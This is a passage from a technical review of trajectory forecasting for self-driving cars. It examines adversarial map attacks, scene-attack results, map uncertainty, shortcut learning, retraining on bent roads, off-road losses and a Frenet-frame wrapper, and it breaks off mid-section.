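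*Using Language and Road Manuals to Inform Map Reconstruction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites these results as evidence that online maps are a viable alternative to HD maps. That is a fair reading for average accuracy in ordinary traffic. But each forecaster was trained on maps from the same network that produced its test maps, so it could learn to compensate for that network's usual mistakes. The kinds of mistakes an attack causes may be rare in training.

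The results also show why nobody can calculate the loss of forecasting accuracy from the loss of map precision in the attack studies. MapTRv2's mean precision is about 10 points higher than MapTR's, a larger gap than the drops that Hu and colleagues caused, yet DenseTNT did worse with MapTRv2's maps. Average precision covers every line in the scene, but a forecast may depend on a single edge at a fork. A false edge there could affect one vehicle's forecast much more than the average suggests, especially if the forecaster is designed to follow the map closely.

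### Passing the map's uncertainty to the forecaster

A mapping network could warn the forecaster about lines that it may have wrong. Gu and colleagues made each network output a scale b alongside every coordinate, where a larger b means a less certain position. If the coordinate is off by e metres, the training loss is

log(2b) + e/b

For a given error e, this is lowest when b = e, so training pushes b towards the typical size of the error in similar images. The forecaster receives b together with the coordinates. In tests, b grew with distance and was larger where parked cars hid the road edge.

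With HiVT, the other forecaster, adding the uncertainty lowered the miss rate by 7 to 15%, depending on the mapping network. In one example from a tunnel-like entrance, StreamMapNet put a false road boundary across the middle of the road, much like the false boundaries that MIRAGE creates. DenseTNT's forecast went wrong there, but it nearly matched the true path when the forecaster received the uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction* (2026) also shows scenes in which the forecast crosses a road boundary unless the forecaster receives uncertainty. These are selected examples, and neither study gives an overall off-road rate.

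The benefit is less reliable for DenseTNT. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Mapping Uncertainty for Mapless Trajectory Prediction*, repeated the comparison and found that using map uncertainty raised DenseTNT's miss rate with three of the four mapping networks. Their own method runs the forecaster with and without uncertainty and uses a small network to weigh the two results. It also allows the errors in a point's two coordinates to be correlated. They report a miss rate up to 23.6% lower than with the method of Gu and colleagues, but in that case the earlier method had done worse than DenseTNT without uncertainty, and the reduction compared with plain DenseTNT is about 7.5%.

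Zhang and colleagues also found that map uncertainty helps mainly when a vehicle is about to change how it turns, for example when it enters a curve from a straight road. In steady driving, it increased HiVT's average error by about 2 mm, which is negligible. A false map is probably also most harmful just before a vehicle changes how it turns, because the motion history doesn't yet show the change and the forecaster has to rely on the map.

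Both methods treat the errors of neighbouring points as independent, although a straightening attack moves a whole stretch of road edge together. Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, model the errors along a line jointly, with the covariance matrix

Σ = D + κLLᵀ

D holds the separate error of each coordinate, and the columns of L describe ways the whole line can shift or bend. κ sets the weight of these joint errors. The network can therefore pass on uncertainty about a curve as a whole. But the distribution still centres on one shape, so it is awkward for expressing uncertainty about whether a road forks or runs straight on.

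None of these four studies tests an attack. A light that hides part of the road edge may resemble a parked car closely enough to raise b and usefully warn the forecaster, but a disturbance that leaves the image looking normal might not raise b. Lou and colleagues estimated MapTR's uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much its output varied. The uncertainty was 0.178 when the network wrongly turned an asymmetric road into a symmetric one, against 0.464 when it output an asymmetric road. The network was therefore more confident when it made the mistake that the straightening attack is meant to cause. This measure differs from b, and the mistakes occurred without an attack, but a forecaster that relied on it would follow the false straight road.

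The missing experiment would need little new material, since the attack and forecasting tests both use nuScenes data and MapTR. A team could run the attacked images through MapTR, give the resulting maps to HiVT and DenseTNT with and without the map uncertainty estimates, and count the predicted points that fall outside the real drivable area.

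## Why forecasters miss the bend

A forecaster may predict that a vehicle will leave a bent road even though the bend is in its input. There are three main explanations. The forecaster may rely on the vehicle's past motion and make little use of the map. Its training data may have contained too few sharp bends. Or its coordinate system may represent every new curve as an unfamiliar pattern. More than one of these could be true, and each calls for a different fix.

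### The motion history as a shortcut

In shortcut learning, a network relies on a clue that gives the right answer in training but fails when conditions change. Bahari and colleagues speculate that motion history is such a clue. They looked through the training data and found that in most scenes the history contains enough information to predict the future path, so the network has little need for the map. They did not count these scenes. Scene attack removes the clue because the history comes from a vehicle on a different road.

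Hallgarten and colleagues noticed that the forecasts of LaneGCN and MultiPath++ hardly change when the road does, and they also suspect that the models extrapolate from past motion. Extrapolation works on a straight road and in the middle of a corner. It fails when a turn lies ahead and the vehicle hasn't started to steer, but a vehicle spends little time in that situation. If a car meets one bend every 30 seconds, there are only about three seconds in each 30 when a three-second forecast reaches into a bend that the car's past motion doesn't yet show.

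A forecaster can predict a turn without a map once the turn has begun. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) presents a map-free forecaster trained on Argoverse and tested on campus roads. In its example of a curve, the vehicle's past path already changes direction, and the six predicted paths continue the turn.

The datasets contain plenty of easy driving. *UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 54 to 68% of trajectories in Waymo Open Motion, Argoverse 2 and nuScenes are straight. It also compared each vehicle's final position with the prediction of a linear Kalman filter, which here extrapolates the past motion. The two were less than 10 m apart for about 24% of trajectories in Waymo, 42% in nuScenes and 46% in Argoverse 2.

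These figures support the hypothesis less than they seem to, because the measure counts errors in speed as well as direction. Over six seconds, a speed error of 1.7 m/s is enough to put a forecast 10 m off. Testing the hypothesis requires knowing the share of scenes in which a vehicle's past motion is enough to predict its direction.

LaneGCN clearly did better than the straight-ahead rule on smooth turns, so it must follow some of those bends. "Hardly change" is also too strong there.

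### Taking the history away

If the history misleads the forecaster, hiding it should help. To test this, Hallgarten and colleagues trained one version of each network with the target vehicle's history missing from half of the training scenes, and another that never received the history. The table gives the off-road probability.

| Forecaster | Original roads | Double turn | Ripple road |
|---|---|---|---|
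| MultiPath++ | 1.7% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| History missing in half of training | 1.6% | 69.7% | 74.5% |
| No history at all | 1.8% | 73.8% | 78.1% |
| LaneGCN | 0.7% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| History missing in half of training | 0.7% | 59.6% | 57.2% |
| No history at all | 1.0% | 68.6% | 67.8% |

(The table leaves out smooth turns because some of the published entries look like misprints. Two of the MultiPath++ miss rates there are identical to those on the original roads.)

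Hiding the history half the time during training made MultiPath++ slightly worse and LaneGCN about four points better. This is a weak test of the shortcut hypothesis, because the network can rely on the history again at test time. LaneGCN's improvement could also be chance, since Hallgarten and colleagues report only one result for each version.

Removing the history altogether is a more informative test, because the network then can't extrapolate past motion. LaneGCN without history had an off-road probability of only 1.0% on the original roads, compared with 14.5% for the straight-ahead rule, so it must infer much of the direction of travel from the map. Yet it still fails on more than two thirds of double turns. Reliance on the history can't explain these failures. The network has learned to use ordinary maps in a way that doesn't carry over to bent ones.

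Removing the past positions doesn't remove the vehicle's heading, because both networks use coordinates centred on the vehicle, with the x-axis pointing forward. A network could therefore still learn that most vehicles continue along the x-axis.

The test also puts the versions without history at a disadvantage. Scene attack slows the vehicle by changing its history, and a network that doesn't receive the history can't respond to the slowdown. It may predict ordinary speeds, which take the path further into the bend. This could explain why the off-road probability rose by about five to seven points, but not why it didn't fall.

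History is also too useful to discard. Without it, minADE on the original roads rose from 0.65 to 0.98 m for LaneGCN and from 0.77 to 1.14 m for MultiPath++.

### Unsuitable coordinates or too few bends

Most forecasters output positions in fixed x–y coordinates. A car driving at 9 m/s along the middle of its lane covers 27 m in three seconds. The table shows where it ends up on three roads, in x–y coordinates and in a Frenet frame, which measures distance along the lane's centreline and sideways offset from it.

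| Road | Endpoint in x–y coordinates | Endpoint in the Frenet frame |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | (27.0, 0.0) | (27, 0) |
| Curve of 60 m radius | (26.1, 6.0) | (27, 0) |
| Curve of 15 m radius | (14.6, 18.4) | (27, 0) |

In x–y coordinates, the network has to learn different output numbers for each lane shape. If it has learned them only for straight roads and gentle curves, it has to extrapolate to a bend with a 15 m radius. In the Frenet frame, the same behaviour has the same output numbers whatever the shape of the lane.

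HPTR represents lanes and vehicles by their positions and headings relative to one another, so its input doesn't depend on the viewpoint from which the scene is described. It still had an off-road rate of 66% when Abouelazm and colleagues attacked it, so the choice of origin and axes is not the main problem. A sharper curve changes the angles between successive pieces of lane, and those angles remain unfamiliar in relative coordinates.

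The coordinate explanation is hard to separate from the shortage of bends in the training data, because a network's coordinates affect how many bends it needs to see. A network that worked in lane coordinates could learn much of what it needs from straight roads, while one that had to learn each curvature separately would need examples of all of them.

More data helps with turns. Feng and colleagues trained the forecaster MTR once on about 32,000 trajectories from nuScenes and once on about two million from all three datasets, then tested both versions on nuScenes. Their score, where lower is better, is minFDE plus a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster assigned to its best mode.

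| Type of trajectory | Trained on nuScenes | Trained on all three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.58 | 2.31 | −10% |
| Right turn | 4.82 | 3.53 | −27% |
| Left turn | 4.85 | 2.82 | −42% |
| Right U-turn | 8.13 | 2.98 | −63% |

This fits the idea that nuScenes has too few turns, although many of these vehicles had presumably begun to turn within their motion history.

In the same experiment, more data helped little in the cases where past motion is least useful. A training set about 63 times as large improved the score by 34% for trajectories that ended 30 to 50 m from the Kalman filter's prediction, but only from 4.25 to 4.20 for those that ended 50 to 100 m away. The latter group includes sudden changes of speed as well as turns, so the result doesn't prove that more recordings wouldn't help at bends, but it is a reason not to rely on them.

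### Real roads held out of training

Bent roads combine an unfamiliar shape with an artificial history. Researchers can separate the two by keeping some real road shapes out of training, then testing on them with drivers' real histories from those roads.

Ye, Zhou and Wang (2023), in *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization*, did this with Argoverse 1. They described each scene by 21 features, such as how sharply the lanes change direction, compressed these to two numbers and sorted the scenes into ten clusters. They trained and validated on scenes from seven clusters and tested on the 66,412 scenes in the other three. The table shows how much higher minFDE was on these unseen scenes than on the validation scenes.

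| Method | x–y coordinates | Frenet frame |
|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | +5.3% | +1.6% |
| WIMP | +11.9% | +1.9% |
| HiVT | +14.5% | +1.9% |
| Nearest neighbour with map | +170% | +17.6% |

Changing the coordinates removed most of the loss without adding any training scenes. This result fits both the coordinate explanation and the shortcut hypothesis. In a Frenet frame, a vehicle that keeps its past speed and sideways offset follows the lane, so a forecaster could still predict the bend by extrapolating past motion. Even the straight-ahead rule, which involves no learning, almost never predicted a path off the road when it was applied along the lanes.

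LaneGCN's 5% loss on unseen roads is much smaller than the rise in its off-road rate from 1% to 66% under scene attack, but the two tests differ. Ye and colleagues measured average distance, and their unseen roads still came from Pittsburgh and Miami and were probably less extreme than the worst of 60 bends. Their vehicles also had real histories, in which a driver nearing a curve may already be slowing down or steering. If that last difference matters most, forecasters cope with unfamiliar real curves partly because the driver's earlier motion reveals them, as the shortcut hypothesis would predict. The published results don't show how much each difference contributes.

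The ControlledShifts benchmark of Navarro and colleagues shows a similar pattern for newer forecasters on Waymo data. On unseen layouts, the four that use a map lost accuracy, from about 8% for Wayformer and MTR to 37% for AutoBots, while the small network without a map improved slightly. This suggests that the map-based forecasters had learned something about familiar layouts that did not transfer to new ones.

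Some details weaken that reading. The small network receives neither the map nor the other vehicles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the map's effect. Its miss rate rose too, by 6.7%, not much less than the 7.7 to 10.7% rise for the four larger forecasters.

The held-out roads are also mostly straight, so they are poorly suited to studying bends. The varied junctions stayed in the training set. On a straight road, much of the error probably comes from misjudged speed, and Navarro and colleagues identify braking and accelerating as the remaining difficulty.

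The 37% figure for AutoBots is especially uncertain because Navarro and colleagues trained each forecaster only once per benchmark. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained forecasters nine times on different parts of Argoverse 2. AutoBots' scores varied widely between runs, while Wayformer's varied little.

Doing well on these held-out roads doesn't seem to predict doing well at bends. Wayformer lost much less accuracy than AutoBots in ControlledShifts, but the scene attack affected it more. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* reports that the attack multiplied Wayformer's off-road metric by 3.3 on nuScenes and 6.1 on Argoverse 2. For AutoBots the factors were 2.4 and 4.0.

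### Other cities and other datasets

Moving a forecaster to another city changes the roads much more, but it also changes many other things. Feng and colleagues trained AutoBots on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan, a planning dataset. The table uses the same score as before.

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
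| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every version did best in the city where it was trained. The version trained in Pittsburgh did almost as well in Boston as the local one, but the version trained in Boston did badly in Pittsburgh. A difference in road layout alone would not produce this asymmetry. The Pittsburgh samples may cover a wider range of driving. The Singapore version transfers worst, according to Feng and colleagues because traffic there drives on the left.

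Accuracy drops even more when a forecaster is tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. On Argoverse 2, MTR scored 2.08 after training on Argoverse 2 itself, 3.63 after training on Waymo and 4.50 after training on nuScenes (lower is better). Waymo is by far the largest of the three, but size doesn't fully explain why it transfers better. When Feng and colleagues trained AutoBots separately on 30,000 samples from each dataset, Waymo still gave the best average score over the three datasets, at 3.89 against 4.21 for Argoverse 2 and 4.91 for nuScenes. Waymo has about twice as many left and right turns as the other two, so variety seems to matter.

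In the experiment closest to a test on real curves, Schumann and colleagues took forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 and tested them on roundabouts in Germany. The table gives minFDE in metres.

| Forecaster | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Then briefly retrained on roundabouts | Trained only on roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 6.34 | 3.59 | 3.62 |
| Wayformer | 8.07 | 2.68 | 2.98 |
| AutoBots | 12.46 | 3.18 | 3.99 |
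| FJMP | 15.07 | 6.99 | 5.78 |

The forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 had 1.8 to 3.1 times the error of those trained on roundabouts. The histories here are real, so an artificial mismatch between history and road can't explain the difference. Brief retraining, with a twentieth of the usual number of passes through the data, brought the final error of three of the four forecasters below that achieved by training on roundabouts alone. These networks can evidently learn to forecast traffic at roundabouts, which suggests that the main problem was a lack of suitable examples rather than an unsuitable design.

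Still, the errors may have little to do with curvature. Schumann and colleagues selected moments when a driver about to enter the roundabout could either give way or go first. A forecaster that predicts the wrong choice can be many metres out even if it predicts the right path through the roundabout. They report no off-road rates, which would have helped to distinguish errors about who goes first from errors about the path.

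### What "overfitting to common layouts" means

Although it is convenient to say that forecasters overfit to common road layouts, these studies don't test for overfitting in the statistical sense. A model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new examples of the same kind, and the studies don't report errors on the training scenes. LaneGCN's off-road rate of 1% on the original Argoverse scenes isn't a sign of overfitting either.

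The phrase could also mean that forecasters memorise particular roads. In tests by Ye and colleagues, the error of a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts by looking up similar recorded examples, nearly tripled on unseen road shapes. The errors of LaneGCN, WIMP and HiVT rose by only 5 to 15%, so those three have clearly learned something more general than particular roads.

The results do support a looser meaning, in which forecasters learn how vehicles move on the kinds of layout in their training data and predict less accurately on other kinds. Even then, "common" is not quite the right word. The unseen roads in ControlledShifts were long and straight, which is not rare in the world, and they caused errors because they were missing from training. A forecaster trained mainly on complicated junctions may therefore also need more straight roads, not just sharp bends.

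### Why tiny map changes can matter more than a bend

Faint changes to a map image, or shifts of lane points by up to a metre, produced large errors, even though a forecaster that makes little use of the map should be hard to attack through it. The contradiction arises partly because the two sets of experiments tested different forecasters. Those that failed to follow bends included LaneGCN, WIMP and MultiPath++, while the tampering experiments used Trajectron++, AgentFormer, PGP and LaPred. Running both tests on one forecaster would show whether the two weaknesses occur together.

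There is no contradiction in principle, because a network can respond strongly to its map without responding correctly. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the number of inputs explains the effect of faint changes, since a map image has so many pixels that tiny effects can add up. A simplified example shows how. Suppose the map image has 10,000 pixels, and a change of 1 in any pixel moves the predicted endpoint sideways by 0.02 m, to the left for some pixels and to the right for others. An attacker who knows the directions changes every pixel by 0.025 so that all the effects point the same way. The endpoint moves by

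10,000 × 0.025 × 0.02 = 5 m

With random directions, most of the effects cancel, and the typical movement is only

√10,000 × 0.025 × 0.02 = 0.05 m

Now suppose a bend redraws 2,000 pixels completely, changing each by 1. If training never linked this pattern to a turn, its effects also largely cancel, and the endpoint moves by about

√2,000 × 1 × 0.02 ≈ 0.9 m

The attacker's faint change therefore has more than five times the effect of the bend, even though the bend is easy to see and should move the forecast by many metres. Real forecasters don't simply add up pixel effects like this. The argument is also weaker for vector maps because they contain fewer numbers, although a shift of up to 1 m in every lane coordinate isn't tiny.

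Forecasters may also miss the bend because they use the map to choose among manoeuvres they already know, such as turning left or right at a junction. Gibson and colleagues observed that increasing the changes to the map image often made Trajectron++ switch from one predicted mode to another. Changes to the motion history did this much less often. If the map works this way, a small change to it can switch the choice and cause a large error. Following a curve the network has never met requires a new path, which none of the familiar manoeuvres provides. This is an inference from limited evidence, but it fits the tampering results, where most of the largest errors occurred at intersections.

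Image-recognition networks can have the same two weaknesses. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that they can be too sensitive to irrelevant changes and also not sensitive enough to relevant ones. The researchers could alter what almost any image showed without changing the network's internal response. A forecaster that keeps predicting straight driving after the road has bent has the second weakness, because it doesn't respond to a relevant change.

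Fixing one weakness can make the other worse. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers trained to withstand small changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that mattered. Nobody has shown this for trajectory forecasters, but they could have the same problem. The tampering experiments moved lane points by up to 1 m in each coordinate. A smooth turn of transformation power 1, with the length and exponent of the earlier example, moves the road by less than 1 m until about 22 m ahead of the vehicle. A forecaster trained to ignore every shift of up to 1 m would also ignore the beginning of a real, gentle bend.

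## Retraining on bent roads and penalising off-road forecasts

If forecasts leave bent roads because the training data contains too few sharp bends, training on more of them should help. Bahari and colleagues tried this with LaneGCN, and its hard off-road rate under the full attack fell from 66% to 46%. Other teams instead added a penalty to the training loss for predicted points that lie off the road. Neither method changes the forecaster's design.

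### Fine-tuning LaneGCN

Bahari and colleagues started from the trained LaneGCN, mixed bent scenes into the original training data, and trained for another 10 epochs (passes through the data). They don't give the proportions of the mix.

| Transformation power | SOR, before → after | HOR, before → after | Fall in HOR, points | Fall in HOR, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% → 1% | 8% → 7% | 1 | 13% |
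| 3 | 12% → 6% | 35% → 21% | 14 | 40% |
| 5 | 19% → 10% | 49% → 30% | 19 | 39% |
| 7 | 22% → 13% | 58% → 38% | 20 | 34% |
| 9 | 23% → 14% | 66% → 46% | 20 | 30% |

Bahari and colleagues write that the gains are higher in extreme cases, which is true in percentage points, but the relative gain is largest at power 3 and shrinks as the bends get sharper. At power 9, the fine-tuned network fails almost as often as the original did at power 5. The gain at power 1 could be between zero and two points, because the published rates are whole numbers.

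LaneGCN could learn something about bends without losing accuracy on ordinary roads. Its average and final displacement errors on the original scenes were 1.35 and 2.98 m both before and after fine-tuning.

But the fine-tuned network's forecasts still leave the road in nearly half of the attacked scenes, compared with 1% of the original scenes before fine-tuning. If about 19% of scenes are almost impossible to attack, as the earlier figures for LaneGCN imply, the rate among the rest is about 56%. On average, 30% of the points in a failed forecast are off the road, down only slightly from 35% before fine-tuning. Hallgarten and colleagues cut off-road forecasts by more than 90% by changing the coordinates in which the forecaster works.

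It is also unclear whether Bahari and colleagues searched for new worst-case bends after fine-tuning. If they reused the bends that had made the original LaneGCN fail, an HOR of 46% means that the fine-tuned network still failed on about 70% of those scenes. That would look unimpressive, because WIMP failed on only 61% of them without any training on bends. If they searched again, the fall to 46% is a real gain against an attack tailored to the new network. The paper describes the search as specific to each model, which suggests that they did search again.

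### A general skill or three familiar shapes?

The bends in the test and training data come from the same three formulas and all start 5 m ahead of the vehicle. The network may have become better at using road geometry in general, or it may have learned only what to predict when a lane starts to shift in one of three ways at that distance.

Bahari and colleagues show a scene in which the original network's forecast continued the vehicle's past motion off the road, while the fine-tuned network's forecast followed the bend. They take this as a sign that the network now reasons more about the scene. It probably uses the map more on bends like this one, but one example can't show whether it also does so on other road shapes.

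A few simple tests could show whether the fine-tuned network can handle bends unlike those it was trained on. One is to fine-tune on smooth and double turns only, then test on ripple roads. Leaving out double turns instead would be a weaker test, because a double turn begins exactly like a smooth turn. Another is to start the test bends 15 m ahead instead of 5 m. The team had also built a lane-merge test and found real places on OpenStreetMap where LaneGCN failed, but they don't report how the fine-tuned network did on either. The most convincing test would use real curves of a kind absent from the training data, with the motion histories of the drivers who took them.

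Research on online map construction gives reason for caution about retraining on bent roads. Some mapping networks start from an old map, and developers train them to cope with outdated maps by artificially altering current ones. *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior Informed HD Map* (2024) tested such networks on real road changes collected over several years and found a substantial gap between artificial and real changes. Forecasting is a different task, but a forecaster retrained on invented roads must also work on real ones.

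### Labels for roads nobody has driven

Each training scene needs a label, which is the path the network should have predicted, but the bent roads have no recorded paths because nobody has driven them. Bahari and colleagues don't explain in their paper or its supplement how they made the labels. Their pictures of bent scenes include a "ground truth" path, so they probably bent the recorded future path with the same formula they used for the lanes.

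That gives the label the right direction but, unless they also corrected it, the wrong speed. The formula adds sideways movement without reducing forward movement, so the vehicle covers a longer path in the same time. If a car drives at a steady 9.3 m/s, the speed cap for the example smooth turn, its bent label has it moving at about 10.2 m/s at the tightest point of the bend. That requires a sideways acceleration of 0.83 g, more than the 0.7 g the cap allows. By the end of the curve, the car has sped up to 10.8 m/s, whereas a real driver would have slowed down.

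Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-training on Synthetic Driving Data for Trajectory Prediction*, criticise such labels as simple geometric transformations that ignore whether the motion is feasible and realistic. They bent Argoverse 1 maps into smooth and double turns but had a rule-based planner drive a simulated car along them. For each step, the planner weighs the cost

C = 5a² + 5κv² + (v − v_d)²

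where a is the acceleration, κ the curvature of the road, v the speed and v_d the desired speed, which varies between 6 and 15 m/s. At constant speed, the cost is lowest when

v = v_d / (1 + 5κ)

At the tightest point of the example smooth turn, κ is 0.0788 per metre, so the best steady speed is about 28% below the desired one. The planner therefore has a reason to slow down for bends. (The exponent of 20 that the paper gives for its bends is probably a misprint, since it would produce a radius of little more than a metre, too tight for any car.)

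In 20 hours of computing, the team generated 370,000 single-vehicle scenes, 205,000 on the original maps and 165,000 on bent ones. They then pre-trained DenseTNT, the forecaster from the online-mapping experiments, by hiding half the lanes in a scene and having the network reconstruct them. Afterwards they trained it on real scenes as usual.

| Pre-training scenes | Miss rate | minFDE | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
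| None | 9.73% | 1.067 m | 0.805 m |
| Original maps | 9.40% | 1.052 m | 0.769 m |
| Original and bent maps | 9.20% | 1.034 m | 0.757 m |

Adding the bent maps improved all three scores, though the gain in minFDE was less than 2 cm. Adding them presumably also made the pre-training set 80% larger, so the bends themselves may not explain the improvement.

The way synthetic scenes are used in training seems to matter. When Li and colleagues mixed them with real ones, minFDE fell by 1.0%. When they first pre-trained the network on synthetic scenes to reconstruct hidden vehicle paths, then moved to real data, it fell by 3.8%. They attribute the difference to a bias that the network picks up from synthetic driving when it trains on both kinds of scene in the same way. Bahari and colleagues used a mixture, so pre-training might have worked better for them as well. But Li and colleagues tested only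 on ordinary Argoverse scenes, so we can't tell from their results whether a forecaster trained on realistic labels keeps its predictions on a bent road.

Synthetic scenes don't always help, even on ordinary roads. Feng and colleagues pre-trained AutoBots on 30,000 computer-generated scenarios and then fine-tuned it on nuScenes, but it did not perform substantially better than without the generated scenarios. They attribute this to the difference between real and synthetic data and the simplicity of the generated scenes. A survey, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), describes a similar limit in rule-generated paths, which lack varied driving styles and close interaction between vehicles. These shortcomings may matter less for bends, where the forecaster mainly needs to learn that vehicles follow the road.

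### Penalising off-road points

Ordinary training does little to keep all of a forecaster's modes on the road. The usual "winner takes all" loss corrects only the mode closest to the recorded path, so the other modes can leave the road without affecting the loss.

An off-road loss gives the network a reason to correct such modes. Simply counting off-road points wouldn't work, because the count doesn't change when a point moves slightly, so it has no useful gradient. Ahmad Rahimi and Alexandre Alahi, who also worked on scene attack, use distance instead in *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*:

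Off-road loss = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ max(φ(yₜⁱ) + m, 0)

Here M is the number of modes and yₜⁱ is the position that mode i predicts for step t. The signed distance φ from this point to the edge of the drivable area is positive outside the area and negative inside it. The margin m extends the penalty to points just inside the edge.

The forecast in the earlier example drifted to the right by 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8 m on a road with a kerb 1.9 m from the centreline. With no margin, only the last two points count, and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0 m. With a margin of 1 m, the fourth point also counts, and the loss is 0.3 + 1.1 + 1.9 = 3.3 m. If this path is one of six modes and the other five have zero loss, the average loss is 0.17 m without the margin and 0.55 m with it.

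Off-road penalties predate scene attack. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving network at Waymo with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. They also perturbed the recorded driving so that the network would encounter situations where the penalties applied. Niedoba, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Movement Prediction of Traffic Actors using Off-road Loss and Bias Mitigation*, proposed an off-road loss for forecasting other road users.

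Later versions differ mainly in how they measure the violation. *Ellipse Loss for Scene-Compliant Motion Prediction* (2020) draws the predicted path into a top-down image of the map and accounts for the vehicle's size. *SV-WAM* (2026) applies a signed distance to a self-driving car's whole outline to keep its own planned path on the road. *DRIFT* (2026), also a planning method, gives every point outside the road the same fixed penalty and relies on the ordinary imitation loss to pull those points back. The paper describes its penalty as a regulariser, not a safety guarantee.

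Rahimi and Alahi add two more losses. The direction loss penalises a predicted point if no centreline is both close to it and pointing roughly in the predicted direction of travel. It can therefore penalise a path into oncoming traffic, which the off-road loss ignores. The diversity loss rewards modes for being far apart but counts only those that stay on the road, because the network could otherwise increase its diversity by sending some modes off the road.

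### AutoBots and Wayformer on bent roads

Rahimi and Alahi trained the forecasters AutoBots and Wayformer with these losses on ordinary scenes, then tested them with scene attack. Their off-road metric has the same form as the off-road loss, summing distances over all time steps and averaging over the modes, so unlike HOR it is not a percentage. With no margin, moving every off-road point from 4 m beyond the kerb to 2 m would halve the metric but leave HOR unchanged.

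The table gives this metric on original and bent roads (original → bent), averaged over kinds and degrees of bend.

| Forecaster and dataset | No added loss | Off-road loss | All three losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBots, nuScenes | 1.93 → 4.69 | 1.09 → 3.34 | 1.01 → 3.09 |
| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | 0.30 → 1.19 | 0.21 → 1.01 | 0.19 → 0.80 |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 2.73 → 8.89 | 1.58 → 7.41 | 1.67 → 6.93 |
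| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 0.68 → 4.16 | 0.28 → 1.69 | 0.44 → 3.53 |

Every version with added losses did better on bent roads than the forecaster without them. With all three losses, the metric on bent roads fell by 34% and 33% for AutoBots and by 22% and 15% for Wayformer, an average drop of 26%. Rahimi and Alahi report an average drop of 37%, which matches the table only if one picks the better of the two versions in each case.

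The losses helped more on the original roads, where using all three reduced the metric by 35 to 48%. This makes sense, because the network was trained with the penalty only on ordinary roads, which had no sharp bends. Even with all three losses, both forecasters scored worse on bent roads than they had on the original roads without any added loss.

Combining all three losses beat the off-road loss alone in three of the four cases. The exception was Wayformer on Argoverse 2, where the off-road loss alone cut the score on bent roads by 59%, from 4.16 to 1.69, but the score with all three losses was 3.53. One possible reason is that the networks with only the off-road loss were trained from scratch, while those with all three were fine-tuned for just 10 epochs, because the diversity loss makes training unstable if it is present from the start. Rahimi and Alahi acknowledge that this may limit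 the improvement. It can't be the whole explanation, since training differed in the same way in the three cases where the combination did better. Chance may also have played a part, as there is only one published result per version.

Accuracy on ordinary roads changed little overall. The largest change in minFDE was an improvement from 1.86 to 1.68 m, for AutoBots on Argoverse 2 with the off-road loss. The largest increase in error was from 2.47 to 2.61 m, for Wayformer on nuScenes with all three losses. Rahimi and Alahi weighted each added loss to keep accuracy close to the original. A heavier penalty could keep more points on the road but reduce accuracy more.

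They didn't publish scene-attack results for the direction loss alone, although it looks promising for bends. On ordinary roads it reduced the off-road metric about as much as the off-road loss did. For Wayformer on nuScenes, for example, the direction loss reduced the metric from 2.73 to 1.56, and the off-road loss reduced it to 1.58. At a bend, the direction loss can also respond earlier, because a path that continues straight is pointing the wrong way well before it reaches the kerb.

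Such losses act only during training. *Digital-Twin Losses for Lane-Compliant Trajectory Prediction at Urban Intersections* (2026) presents an extreme case, a forecaster that uses the map only in its training loss and never as an input. Such a network can learn where vehicles drive at familiar intersections, but at an unfamiliar bend it has no map to show that the road turns.

Training with an off-road loss on bent roads would combine the two repairs. It would also avoid much of the labelling problem, because the loss needs a drivable area but no recorded path. *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* used this property to pre-train a forecaster on Argoverse maps alone. This helped considerably when recorded driving was scarce, but the maps were not bent. The network would still need examples of realistic driving, since it could also avoid the penalty by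 predicting that every vehicle stops before the bend.

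## Building the road's shape into the forecaster

Retraining and off-road penalties do not restrict which coordinates a forecaster can output, but two other repairs do. Hallgarten and colleagues straighten the road before the network receives it, and Abouelazm and colleagues make the network choose only among paths between the road's left and right boundaries. Both repairs remove most off-road forecasts on bent roads, but they also make the forecaster depend more on a correct map.

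### The Frenet wrapper

Hallgarten and colleagues call their method a wrapper because it surrounds an existing forecaster without changing the network's design. It works in five steps:

1. **Find candidate centrelines.** The software takes the nearest lane whose direction is within 45° of the vehicle's heading and extends it to 110 m. Where the lane forks, it makes one centreline for each branch.
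2. **Straighten the scene along each centreline.** Every position becomes a distance s along the centreline and a sideways offset d from it, with the vehicle at s = 0.
3. **Forecast.** The network outputs six paths in each straightened scene, so N centrelines give 6N paths.
4. **Map back.** The software converts the paths to ordinary x–y coordinates.
5. **Merge.** A small separate network estimates how likely the vehicle is to follow each centreline. The software then picks the most probable path, discards any others that end within 1 m of it, and repeats this until it has six.

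Each training scene has only one recorded future, so the wrapper uses the centreline closest to that future and keeps the forecaster's usual loss.

Song, Luan and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning*, give the formula for mapping back:

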